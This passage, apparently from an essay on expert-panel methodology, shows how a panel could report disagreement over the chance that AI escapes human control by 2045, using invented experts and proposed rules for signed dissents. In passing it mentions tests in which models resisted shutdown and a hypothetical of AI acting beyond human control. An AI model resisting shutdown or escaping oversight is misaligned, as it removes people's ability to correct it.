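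The panel could also invite outside critics to answer its exact question in writing. It should then report how many it invited and how many replied, keep the critics' answers out of the members' tally, and not treat a failure to reply as agreement.

### One finding written five ways

Suppose a panel of ten estimates the chance that, by 2045, an AI system will act outside human control and people will be unable to regain it. Six members answer 10 per cent or more, and the panel adopts "at least 10 per cent" as its finding. It could report the disagreement in any of these forms (all the people are invented):

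- **Unattributed:** *Most members put the chance at 10 per cent or more, but some thought it was lower.*
- **Tallied:** *Six members put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and four put it lower.*
- **Coded:** *Experts A to J answered 20, 2, 60, 10, 1, 30, 5, 15, 2 and 20 per cent. Expert E (1 per cent) thinks developers would notice a failing system in time to shut it down. Expert C (60 per cent) expects companies to hand over control gradually because it is profitable.*
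- **Signed by a member:** *I put the chance at 1 per cent. The finding relies on tests in which researchers told a model to pursue its goal at any cost. I would raise my estimate if models resisted shutdown in ordinary use. (Dr Haddad)*
- **Citing named outsiders:** *Professor Vance, a Turing Award winner, has called such fears absurd. Professor Imai, another winner, wants governments to halt development.*

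| Form | What a minister learns | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed | The panel disagreed | A company claims that half the panel objected, or a campaigner claims that only one crank did |
| Tallied | The split was six to four | A journalist reports a 60 per cent chance of disaster |
| Coded | How far apart the members are, and some of their reasons | A campaigner quotes only Expert C, or colleagues guess who that is |
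| Signed by a member | One objection in detail, and what would change the dissenter's mind | Critics attack Haddad personally, or a company treats her as speaking for all four |
| Citing named outsiders | Two famous people disagree | A speechwriter quotes whichever laureate suits the minister |

The tally depends on the threshold the panel chose. If the panel had asked who put the chance at 5 per cent or more, seven of the same ten answers would have counted, a majority. At 20 per cent or more, only four would have. A minister's decision about whether to pay for emergency plans shouldn't depend on which tally the panel happened to print. The coded answers let her pick a threshold that fits the cost of the plans.

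Unlike the codes, Haddad's statement lets the minister invite her to a meeting, learn that she runs such tests herself, and ask what she makes of results published since. The minister can also see from her reason which research to watch. Without her name, the statement would keep some of this value, but the minister couldn't question her.

The sentence about Vance and Imai is the least useful of the five, though it would probably get the most press coverage. It contains no estimate or reasons, and neither professor was answering the panel's question.

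A panel can publish everyone's answers under code letters and let any member sign a dissent. If Haddad signed one, readers would know that she is Expert E, since only one answer was 1 per cent. She would have chosen to give up her anonymity, and the other nine would lose only a little of theirs.

### Rules that would limit the harm

A panel that publishes signed dissents should require each one to identify the finding it rejects, explain what is wrong with the evidence and state what would change the dissenter's mind. This prevents a laureate from using a famous name to support an opinion without giving reasons. Experts who have a general doubt that they can't trace to a particular error can express it through their coded estimates.

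Every dissenter should get the same space, whatever prizes they have won. The US National Academies allow 5,000 words, which suits a single study but would take up too much of an annual AI report. A limit of about 500 words in the report would make dissenters choose their best argument. An online annex could hold the calculations, so that the limit wouldn't exclude work like Feynman's.

The majority should publish a reply to each point, and the dissenter should see it before it appears. That would prevent a repeat of the 2011 women's health report, in which the majority accused Lo Sasso of inaccuracies without identifying them. The exchange should start while the main text is still a draft, so that the dissent can improve it. Dang quotes US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make a majority opinion's author refine and clarify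 it.

Beside every name, the panel should print a tally of the members who share that view, for example: *Dr Haddad is one of four members who put the chance below 10 per cent. The other three did not sign her statement.* This makes it harder to present her as either a lone eccentric or the leader of half the panel. Koehler's experiments suggest that a tally alone won't be enough, so the panel should also print the majority's reasons first.

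The panel should list the dissenter's relevant work and financial interests next to the name, and leave out prizes for unrelated work. Journalists will find those prizes anyway, but the panel needn't advertise them. It should list the same details for members of the majority, who may also have financial interests.

Signing a dissent should be voluntary, and the panel should collect everyone's estimates privately before the first discussion. That way, a junior researcher who would never sign a dissent against Bengio or LeCun can still give her estimate.

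Finally, each dissent should be dated, and before the next edition the panel should ask its author whether they still hold that view. Haddad wrote that she would raise her estimate if models resisted shutdown in ordinary use. If they have done so by the following year, readers should be able to see whether she raised her estimate.
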